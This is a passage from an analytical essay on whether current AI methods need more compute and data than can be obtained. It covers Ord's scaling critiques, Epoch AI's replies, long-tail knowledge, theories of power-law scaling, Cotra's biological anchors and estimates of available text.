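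Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, is the best-known statement of the view that scaling yields too little improvement for the compute it requires. Ord starts from the 2020 laws, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, which Ord calls "poor but predictable scaling". In one of Kaplan and colleagues' graphs, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute.

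Power-law growth in compute is still better than exponential growth, but Ord points out that the tractable problems in computer science rarely involve powers higher than 3. He also notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. People noticed each improvement, but in most fields they would expect a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources.

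The exponent of 20 overstates how much compute improvement requires, because the 2020 formula has no term for irreducible loss (E) and so counts all the loss as error that a better model could remove. Any curve that approaches a floor above zero bends away from a power law, so the bend in the Chinchilla curve need not mean, as Ord takes it to, that scaling is even worse than the earlier laws implied. Even a perfect predictor could not halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.97, because half of that is well below E. If accuracy is the reciprocal of the reducible loss, the compute required grows as roughly the sixth power of accuracy, which is still steep but far less so than the 20th.

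How large an improvement looks also depends on the units. Loss is a logarithm, so a fall from 6 to 3 means that the typical probability the model assigns to the right token rises from 0.25 to 5 per cent, a twentyfold improvement. Ord's conclusion that returns diminish still holds under these changes, but the size of the exponent means little unless we specify which measure of quality matters.

Ord anticipates the reply that algorithms keep improving. He cites estimates that training compute has grown fourfold a year and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. He answers that these improvements lower the whole curve of required compute without changing its shape. That seems right, but a threefold reduction each year would offset a 49-fold increase in required compute in about three and a half years if available compute didn't grow,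 and in about 19 months if it grew fourfold a year.

Ord explains why companies kept paying for larger training runs. When the scaling laws appeared, runs were so small that developers could make them thousands of times larger and still afford them. The possible return was also vast, since a system that could do half of all human work would justify spending a great deal. This argument doesn't establish when further scaling would become unaffordable. Ord concludes that progress has been impressive per year but not per dollar. He adds that this inefficiency may mean much better methods exist, as the human mind suggests.

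### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

These laws describe pretraining. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers can improve results with more reinforcement learning, or by letting the finished model reason for longer, which takes more inference compute (the compute used to run a model).

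Ord's essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) compares the gains from inference compute with those from reinforcement-learning compute. His main evidence is a pair of OpenAI graphs showing o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students. Accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 per cent with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent with 100 times the reinforcement-learning compute. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent by reinforcement learning takes 10,000 times the compute. The next model, o3, fits the same pattern, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

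Ord then estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute it would take to match the jump between two generations of GPT, each of which used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. He relies on other researchers' estimates that matching 100 times the training compute takes 1,000 times the inference compute, which is three tenfold increases. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so it would take six, or about a million times the compute.

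The early gains were cheap because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025, seemed to have reached that point. Ord expected that other companies could afford perhaps one more tenfold increase. After that, developers would have to rely on longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model. An answer that needs a chain of thought 30 times as long costs about 30 times as much.

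*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, accepts much of this but objects to the numbers. OpenAI removed the figures from the compute axes of its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes off a handful of points. The efficiency of reinforcement learning also depends heavily on the algorithm. In one study at a much smaller scale, a better algorithm had more than twice the slope of a common alternative.

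Epoch AI also disputes that longer reasoning will remain expensive, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has been falling by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI cautions that this trend may be exaggerated, because smaller models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

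The million-fold figure is the weakest part of Ord's case because it is the product of several rough estimates. His point about who pays, and when, is stronger. A system that reaches human level only by reasoning at great length might cost more than a human worker at first. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that the price would fall, perhaps quickly, but that wouldn't help a developer who couldn't afford to reach human level.

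### What a small drop in loss can buy

Optimists reply that loss is the wrong measure, because small drops in loss have come with large gains in ability. For example, Gopher and Chinchilla used the same compute, and with the corrected constants the formula gives them losses of 2.00 and 1.97, a difference of just over 1 per cent. But Chinchilla answered 67.5 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher.

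Loss is an average over all tokens, and predicting most tokens in ordinary text depends on spelling, grammar and common phrases. Only a few tokens depend on whether the model can do a calculation or follow an argument. A model that learned to do these things would predict those few tokens much better, but its average loss would hardly change.

But steady gains in accuracy on difficult questions have also required compute to grow exponentially. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the rise was about 17 points, though the results were much more scattered around the trend.

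The returns look better when measured by the length of tasks a model can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how capability rises with training compute, because the models within each family share the same algorithms and data. It also relates the scale to how long people take to do tasks that the models can complete.

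Together, these two fits imply that ten times the compute lets a model do tasks that take people about four times as long. On the same assumptions, the 49-fold increase in compute that halves the reducible loss would make the tasks about eleven times as long. A developer might well pay for that, even though the total loss falls by only a few per cent. These numbers are rough, since estimates for separate Llama families range from about three to more than five times as long for each tenfold increase in compute.

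### Compute and capability in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI now publishes an updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that a statistical model estimates the capability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, and that an AI model should score 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles, a gain of about 13 points on the index raises a model's score from 20 to 80 per cent. The calculation makes no assumption about compute or release dates, so any regular trend comes from the benchmark scores.

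According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 ten months later, in June 2026. That 12.5-point gain is about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The slowdown that Ord's estimates suggest had not appeared by then. He allowed for one more jump, and the index doesn't include how much the companies spent, so his claim about the price could still be right. These scores are evidence against the stronger claim that progress had already stalled because adding compute no longer helped.

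They also don't show that larger models were responsible. The three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, score 115, 125 and 129, so a fifty-fold increase in size raised the score about as much as one year of progress at the frontier. In April 2026, Google's Gemma 4 scored 142 with 31 billion parameters. That is 13 points more than the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has about 13 times as many parameters, though benchmark scores may overstate small models' abilities.

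Ho and colleagues tried to separate the contributions of methods and compute. Their central estimate is that better methods alone would raise the frontier by about 0.3 units a year on their original scale, more than half of the total rise of 0.55. The same improvement cuts the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability about sixfold each year. The range around that figure is wide, from no reduction to a fifty-fold one, mainly because the three Llama families give different slopes for capability against compute.

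Those slopes imply that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have needed about 500 times the compute if methods had not improved, though the figure could be anywhere from 200 to 6,000. An increase of 200 times would be expensive and one of 6,000 times may be unaffordable, so the uncertainty matters for the affordability version of the argument.

Better data on compute would help, but outsiders mostly don't have it. Epoch AI says in a comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that training compute figures are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones, which matter most for this question.

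### What the formula leaves open

The formula doesn't specify the loss at which a model reaches human level. E isn't that loss, because it describes a perfect predictor of text, and people don't predict text perfectly. A model could even predict text better than a person, because it remembers more facts and phrases, and still be worse at planning a project. We can therefore use the formula to estimate how much more data and compute each halving takes, but not how many halvings it would take to reach human level.

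Even the distance to E is uncertain. The published and corrected values of E differ by 0.12, while Chinchilla's whole reducible loss is only about 0.16 on the corrected constants. Measuring E directly would take infinitely many parameters and infinite data, so every value is an extrapolation.

Extrapolation is also a problem for the rest of the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs of up to 500 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's largest model trained on 66 times as many. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice on how to divide a compute budget, which is to scale parameters and data together. It doesn't establish that loss will keep falling at the same rate when the budget is a thousand times larger.

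*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that different choices of formula, training set-up and fitting procedure can lead to significantly different conclusions. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one in which the effects of N and D interact. On one large collection of runs, the newer formula roughly halved the error within the fitted range, but the two were almost equally inaccurate far outside it. On a reduced version of the same collection, the Chinchilla formula's error far outside the range was about six times the newer formula's. A formula can therefore fit existing runs very well and still predict much larger ones poorly.

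Predicting a model's ability from its loss is harder still, and benchmark scores don't fully measure that ability. Epoch AI reports in a November 2026 entry in *Our latest work* that it gave GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and four other models tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, including the two that lead the index. So even if we could predict index scores exactly from compute, we would not know how much compute a model needs to match a competent employee.

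## Why do rare and compound concepts need so much data?

A scaling law describes average loss over all text, so it doesn't show which concepts a model has failed to learn. Many of those concepts are rare. In ordinary text, a few items appear very often and most appear rarely, a pattern known as Zipf's law. An item's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. If the most common word makes up 5 per cent of a text, the 10,000th most common appears about once in 200,000 words and the millionth about once in 20 million. A learner that needed to see the millionth word 1,000 times would have to read about 20 billion words.

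Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that most of the knowledge in web text also appears infrequently. If current methods need many exposures to each item, these rare items explain why the methods need so much text.

### Rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by counting, for each question in two standard quiz collections, the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough, since in a sample of 300 matched documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

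Accuracy still rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and over 55 per cent when there were about 10,000, an average gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model of 4.8 billion parameters after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30 per cent of its training data. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the original model mostly couldn't answer those either. This is good evidence that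 the model knows these facts because it trained on the relevant documents.

More web text of the same kind would not help much, because different collections contain the same common facts and lack the same rare ones. Larger models do better, but Kandpal and colleagues extended BLOOM's trend line and estimated that matching people on questions about rare facts would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ for competitive accuracy, a thousand times lower, so neither number is reliable.

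They also found a solution that needs far fewer resources. When they gave smaller models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, the models no longer did worse on rare facts. People look up rare facts too, so a system doesn't need to store all of them to reach human-level intelligence. The resource argument holds only if the same difficulty arises for concepts and skills, which are harder to look up.

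### Rare concepts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied concepts in image models rather than language models in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They tested 10 CLIP models, which match pictures with captions, and 24 models that generate pictures from descriptions. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests, mostly objects such as goldfish but also activities such as brushing teeth. They then counted the training examples in which each concept appeared in both the picture and the caption. The training sets held between 3 million and 400 million examples.

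Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so each tenfold increase in examples went with about the same gain. The phrase "exponential data" in the title refers to this relationship between data and accuracy on a concept. It doesn't imply that the data needed grows exponentially with the concept's complexity, which the impossibility version of the resource argument requires.

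The trend held in two checks. In one, the researchers started with 200 million training examples and removed the 50 million most similar to the test pictures. In the other, they examined models trained entirely on synthetic pictures and captions, with a different mix of concepts. However, the study mostly compares common concepts with rare ones. It does not follow a single concept as its number of examples grows, so it is weaker evidence about cause than Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment.

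Over two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the training sets. Udandarao and colleagues built a new test from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the wormsnake. CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. But the gap narrowed among the larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

### What newer tests add

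In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small language models, with four architectures, on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia, so that differences in training text would not affect the comparison. The models correctly answered 26 to 33 per cent of multiple-choice questions about facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, and 79 to 89 per cent of those about more frequent facts. In every architecture, the larger model scored 2 to 4 points higher on the rarer facts, but size made no consistent difference on the frequent ones. Larger models can therefore learn rare facts from fewer exposures.

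Models have trouble with rare words as well as rare facts. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tests whether models understand the grammar and meaning of rare words. The models were trained on 10 million to 100 million words, about as much language as a child encounters, and they scored much lower on rare words than on frequent ones.

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger models. The researchers asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and used an automated service to check whether the references were real. (One researcher co-founded the service, so the other four checked its accuracy against human judgements.) The quality of a model's references depended on both its size and the number of publications on the topic. Among the papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly, the median had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for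 the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model could recall more obscure work.

In Smith and colleagues' fitted formula, multiplying a model's parameters by ten helps as much as multiplying the number of publications on the topic by about 1,600. This is partly because extra publications also add new facts to learn, which makes them an imperfect measure of exposure. DeepSeek's largest model scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that scoring 0.90 on the rural topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek's model has. (Their published coefficients give a figure closer to 33 trillion.) Both figures are far below the 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁸ parameters that Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM. The tests differ too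 much for this to count as a measured improvement, but the gap shows that such extrapolations are unreliable.

A wrong answer can also mean that a model has stored a fact but can't retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the passage leading up to a fact and had it supply the missing detail. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions about the same fact, worded in different ways and asked in both directions. For example, a model might have to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

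GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Yet they couldn't recall 26 to 34 per cent of them directly, and they still couldn't recall 11 to 12 per cent when they reasoned before answering. Rarity mattered much more for recall than for storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-visited fifth. It could directly recall 63 per cent of the rare facts it had stored and 85 per cent of the popular ones. Reasoning before answering cut this gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

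Wikipedia is a favourable case, since developers make sure to train their models on it and even a little-visited page may appear in the training data many times. Still, the result suggests that a large model may need only a few exposures to store a fact and many more to use it in an unfamiliar context, which is closer to what Lake and colleagues mean by having a concept. Using more compute when the model answers can replace some of those extra exposures.

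### Three explanations of the power law

Rarity might also explain why loss falls as a power law. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that a network learns separate skills and pieces of knowledge, starting with those that are useful most often, and that it either has each one or lacks it. They assume that the k-th most useful skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+α), for some positive α. The reducible loss then depends on how often the model needs a skill it hasn't learned. Once the model has learned the first n skills, that frequency is proportional to 1/n^α, which is a power law.

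Suppose the model needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. In D tokens of text, the n-th skill appears about D/n^(1+α) times, ignoring a constant factor. The model learns the skills that appear at least τ times, so the number it learns grows as (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)). If α is 0.35, close to the exponent for parameters in the Chinchilla formula, ten times the data teaches the model about 5.5 times as many skills. This removes only about 45 per cent of the reducible loss that depends on data, because each new skill is useful less often than the ones before.

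Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data containing 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, the network had to say whether the number of 1s in three particular positions was odd or even. It learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from real language models is weaker. The researchers grouped 10,000 tokens by the parameters that mattered most for predicting them, and found some recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the predicted 1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2. For most tokens, predictions improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one.

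The theory also predicts a data exponent of α/(1+α), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the predicted data exponent is 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. The original constants, which had a data exponent of 0.28, matched the theory much better. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival model in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training steps. It predicts equal exponents for parameters and training steps, which seems closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim that this model fully describes scaling.

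Another explanation is that complex data take more parameters to fit because they vary in many independent ways, even if every part of the data is equally common. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats a network as fitting a smooth surface to data that vary in d independent ways. If we cover the data with patches and fit a simple function on each, halving the width of the patches takes twice as many on a line, four times as many on a square and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The paper predicts that loss falls roughly as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters. Halving the loss would then take twice the parameters when d is 4, eight times when d is 12 and about a thousand times when d is 40.

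The third explanation concerns how networks store concepts. A network represents each token internally as a list of m numbers, where m is the network's width. We can picture each concept as a direction in a space with m dimensions. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another, so a network that kept its concepts completely separate could hold at most m of them. It can hold many more if the directions overlap slightly, so that concepts share neurons, which researchers call superposition. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one concept is active, others appear slightly active too.

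Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a small network that compressed up to 10,240 features into a narrow layer and then reconstructed them. When they discouraged overlap between the directions representing different features, the network stored the most common features and ignored the rest, so the loss depended on how common the ignored features were, much as in Michaud and colleagues' theory. When they encouraged overlap, the network stored every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. The average squared overlap between two directions in a layer of width m is about 1/m, so doubling the width halved the loss, almost regardless of how common the features were.

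Liu and colleagues report that four families of language models are in the second situation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that they fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width, where their theory predicts 1. The review cautions that their measurements concern the final part of the network, which turns its internal state into token probabilities, and don't identify what drives the loss elsewhere.

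The match with scaling laws is good. Smith and colleagues cite a measurement by Liu and colleagues that parameters grow as roughly the 2.5th power of width. Combined with the exponent of 0.91, this means that halving the loss takes about 6.8 times the parameters, close to the 7.3 times that the corrected Chinchilla constants give for the size term. But Sharma and Kaplan's theory gives the same answer as Chinchilla if d is about 11.5. Because such different theories can produce the right curve, matching it is poor evidence for any one of them.

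Which explanation is right matters for the resource argument. If Michaud and colleagues are right, a model lacks a rare skill until it has seen enough examples. If superposition is the main cause, a network may have stored the concept weakly, and a wider network trained on the same text could make it usable. Calderon and colleagues found that large models store rare facts but struggle to recall them, which fits superposition better, at least for facts.

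### How much a network can store

Limited storage could be another reason why models lose rare knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Allen-Zhu and Li, measured storage capacity by training models on artificial facts whose information content they knew exactly. They found that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A model with 7 billion parameters can store about 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter.

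At 2 bits per parameter, DeepSeek's largest model could hold about 3.2 trillion bits, over 200 times as much as the 7-billion-parameter model. Models of this size have plenty of room for encyclopedic knowledge, but they need to see facts repeatedly to store them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. For facts of this kind, learning and recalling them seem to be bigger obstacles than the number of parameters.

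### What a pair of concepts costs

So far we have discussed single facts and concepts, but premise 2 of the resource argument is about complex ones. If a model needs 1,000 exposures to learn a concept that occurs once in a million tokens, a billion tokens of text are enough. DeepSeek's largest model trained on 33,000 times that much.

Suppose an idea joins two such concepts, which occur independently, and the learner has to learn the pair as a new unit. The pair occurs once in 10¹² tokens, so 1,000 exposures take 10¹⁵ tokens, about 30 times DeepSeek's training data. An idea that joins three such concepts would take 10²¹ tokens. Each extra concept multiplies the data required by a million, so the requirement grows exponentially with the number of concepts. If current networks learned this way, no plausible increase in the supply of text would be enough.

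A learner that can combine what it knows doesn't need to study each of the roughly 50 million pairs that 10,000 concepts can form. It learns each concept separately and also learns general ways of putting concepts together, which it can practise on common pairs. The billion tokens that teach it one concept can teach it thousands of others at the same time.

Related concepts tend to appear together in real text, so the example's assumption of independence overstates the difficulty. But some pairs have to be learned as units. Nobody can work out that Dante was born in Florence from separate facts about each. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them did not predict whether a model knew the answer. However well a learner combines concepts, it needs direct evidence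 for arbitrary facts like Dante's birthplace, whereas it can understand a phrase such as "a purple giraffe on a bicycle" from its parts.

### Do networks combine parts?

For objects in pictures, models seem to need many examples of each object but no examples of the combination. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP models on pictures with combinations of objects that never occurred together in the training data. The researchers could accurately predict performance from how often each individual object appeared in that data.

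This is the closest available test of the pair example, and its result is evidence against the exponential version. But it tests an easy kind of combination. Recognising that a picture contains both a dog and a skateboard is easier than working out which one is on top of the other, and much easier than following an argument.

Arora and Goyal, whose theory Michaud and colleagues describe briefly, suggest that predicting a piece of text often requires combining several skills from a larger set. A set of 1,000 skills has about 8 trillion combinations of five. Even if every token in DeepSeek's training data illustrated one combination, and the combinations were spread evenly, each would appear only about four times. A model that could handle most of them therefore couldn't have learned each one separately from 1,000 examples.

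Errors also accumulate when a model combines skills in sequence. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and never checks its work, it gets a 20-step problem right only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. A model can therefore fail at long problems because it carries out individual steps unreliably, even if it combines them correctly.

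ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, tests this kind of sequential reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Many of the rules have several steps, each depending on the result of the previous one. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* and reported that scores fell by a factor of two to three from the first version to the second for every type of system. They took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining concepts.

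Their own figures for the strongest systems don't support this. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored over 96 per cent on the first version and 84.6 per cent on the second, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 93.0 to 68.8 per cent. In separate studies, the average person solved 77 per cent of the first version's puzzles and 60 per cent of the second's, a larger relative drop than Deep Think's. Scores do fall two- to threefold for the small systems that win ARC's competitions under tight computing limits. Vahdati and colleagues suspect that higher spending per puzzle merely masks the weakness in the leading models, but Deep Think's cost per puzzle rose only from about $7 to about $14.

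High scores on new puzzles are good evidence that current models can combine concepts in ways they haven't seen, though developers may have trained them on similar puzzles. It is less clear how much data models need to learn to do this. Vahdati and colleagues note that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. That is far fewer examples than a model would need to learn every combination separately, but far more practice than any of the human test-takers had.

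## How much would human-level AI need, and how much is available?

Premise 3 of the resource argument is that R, the data and compute that current methods need, is more than anyone can obtain. The supply is fairly easy to check, because people can count chips, power stations and web pages. R is much harder to estimate because nobody has built a human-level system, so most estimates start from the human brain, the only working example.

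### How much computing does a brain do?

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain on any task, given the right software. The method he takes most seriously estimates the computation needed to reproduce what the brain's parts do. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a signal crosses each one about 0.1 to 2 times a second, which makes 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ crossings a second. If reproducing what each crossing does takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the whole brain needs very roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the range Carlsmith finds plausible.

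Carlsmith compared this with other methods. One takes an artificial system that already does the work of part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up. Another uses the brain's energy budget, which limits how much computing it can do because physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He also warned that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus on this.

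In 2020 a chip that could do 10¹⁴ FLOP per second cost about $10,000, so a small company could already buy enough chips to do 10¹⁵, though it would also need enough memory and fast enough connections between the chips. This would only cover running a finished system, and training one can take far more compute. Carlsmith mentions an image network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

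### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used Carlsmith's work to estimate how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI explains this as a model whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. This isn't quite human-level intelligence, since such a model might lack some human abilities. Cotra gave six estimates, each based on a different fact about brains.

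| Anchor | What it assumes | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Machines learn about as efficiently as a growing person | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from feedback that takes seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback that takes hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback that takes months or years | 10³⁸ | 20% |
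| Genome | The network needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but feedback takes years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from the compute a brain uses in 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, which is 10²⁴ FLOP at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra thought this was far too low for a machine and multiplied it by about 1,000, because GPT-3 had trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of reading without being transformative, and because babies may start with useful expectations from evolution that a machine would have to learn. She then gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could easily have bought by 2020, since somebody would probably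 have used them to build a transformative model already. That raised the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

For the neural-network anchors, Cotra assumed a model with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than her figure for the brain's synapses. The estimates differ because they assume different horizons. The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one that learns to run a company might wait years to find out whether a decision was good, and each such lesson would take years' worth of computation. We can check the shortest-horizon estimate with the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, under which a model of this size would need 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens and about 10³¹ FLOP, the same as Cotra's median.

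The evolution anchor multiplies about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁵ FLOP per second to get 10⁴¹ FLOP. The second number comes from assuming that about 10²¹ animals were alive at a time, each with the nervous system of a small worm. According to *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would have cost about ten billion times the world's yearly economic output. The estimate could be too low because it leaves out the animals' environment, which an engineer repeating evolution would also have to simulate. It could also be too high, since evolution was a wasteful search that used far more animals than it needed and left much of their survival to luck.

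### Why passing the lifetime anchor did not settle the question

Developers passed 10²⁴ FLOP long ago. Training DeepSeek's largest model took about 10²⁵ FLOP, counting six FLOP per token for each parameter in use. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times the computation of a human lifetime. Neither model can do everything that people can.

This might just mean that the brain does more computing than Carlsmith's central figure suggests. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still less than Grok 4's training used. At 10²¹ FLOP per second, which Carlsmith thinks unlikely, a lifetime comes to 10³⁰ FLOP, far more than Grok 4's training.

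The more likely explanation is that current methods get less out of each operation than a growing brain does. The lifetime anchor counts only what happens after birth, in a brain that evolution had already shaped, and it assumes that a machine's learning algorithm is as good as a person's. The models' shortcomings are strong evidence against that assumption. Lack of compute is therefore not preventing anyone from building a learner as efficient as a person. At 2020 prices, 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $10 million, so hundreds of companies could pay for the training if they knew how to do it. Existing methods would need more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach human-level AI, but how much more is unknown.

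Recent results give a little evidence about the horizon in Cotra's forecast, which is how long feedback takes during training. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post looking back at the forecast, cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. The systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds and some that take hours. The post infers that a horizon of seconds is too short for human-level AI, but a trained model can do tasks much longer than the feedback times in its training. Current models use most of their training data to learn to predict the next token, where feedback is immediate, yet they can do some tasks that take people hours. Skills learned from quick feedback therefore seem to carry over to longer tasks, which favours Cotra's lower estimates. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks probably helped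 too, and nobody has shown that the transfer extends to work that takes years.

### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the amount of public human-written text with the amount developers train on. They estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate for 2024 was 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

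Much web text is junk, and they judged that only 10 to 40 per cent is good enough to use once developers have removed duplicates. Developers can also train on the same text several times, though the model learns less from each pass than from the one before. Together, the passes can be worth as much as training once on up to about five times as much fresh text. These two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

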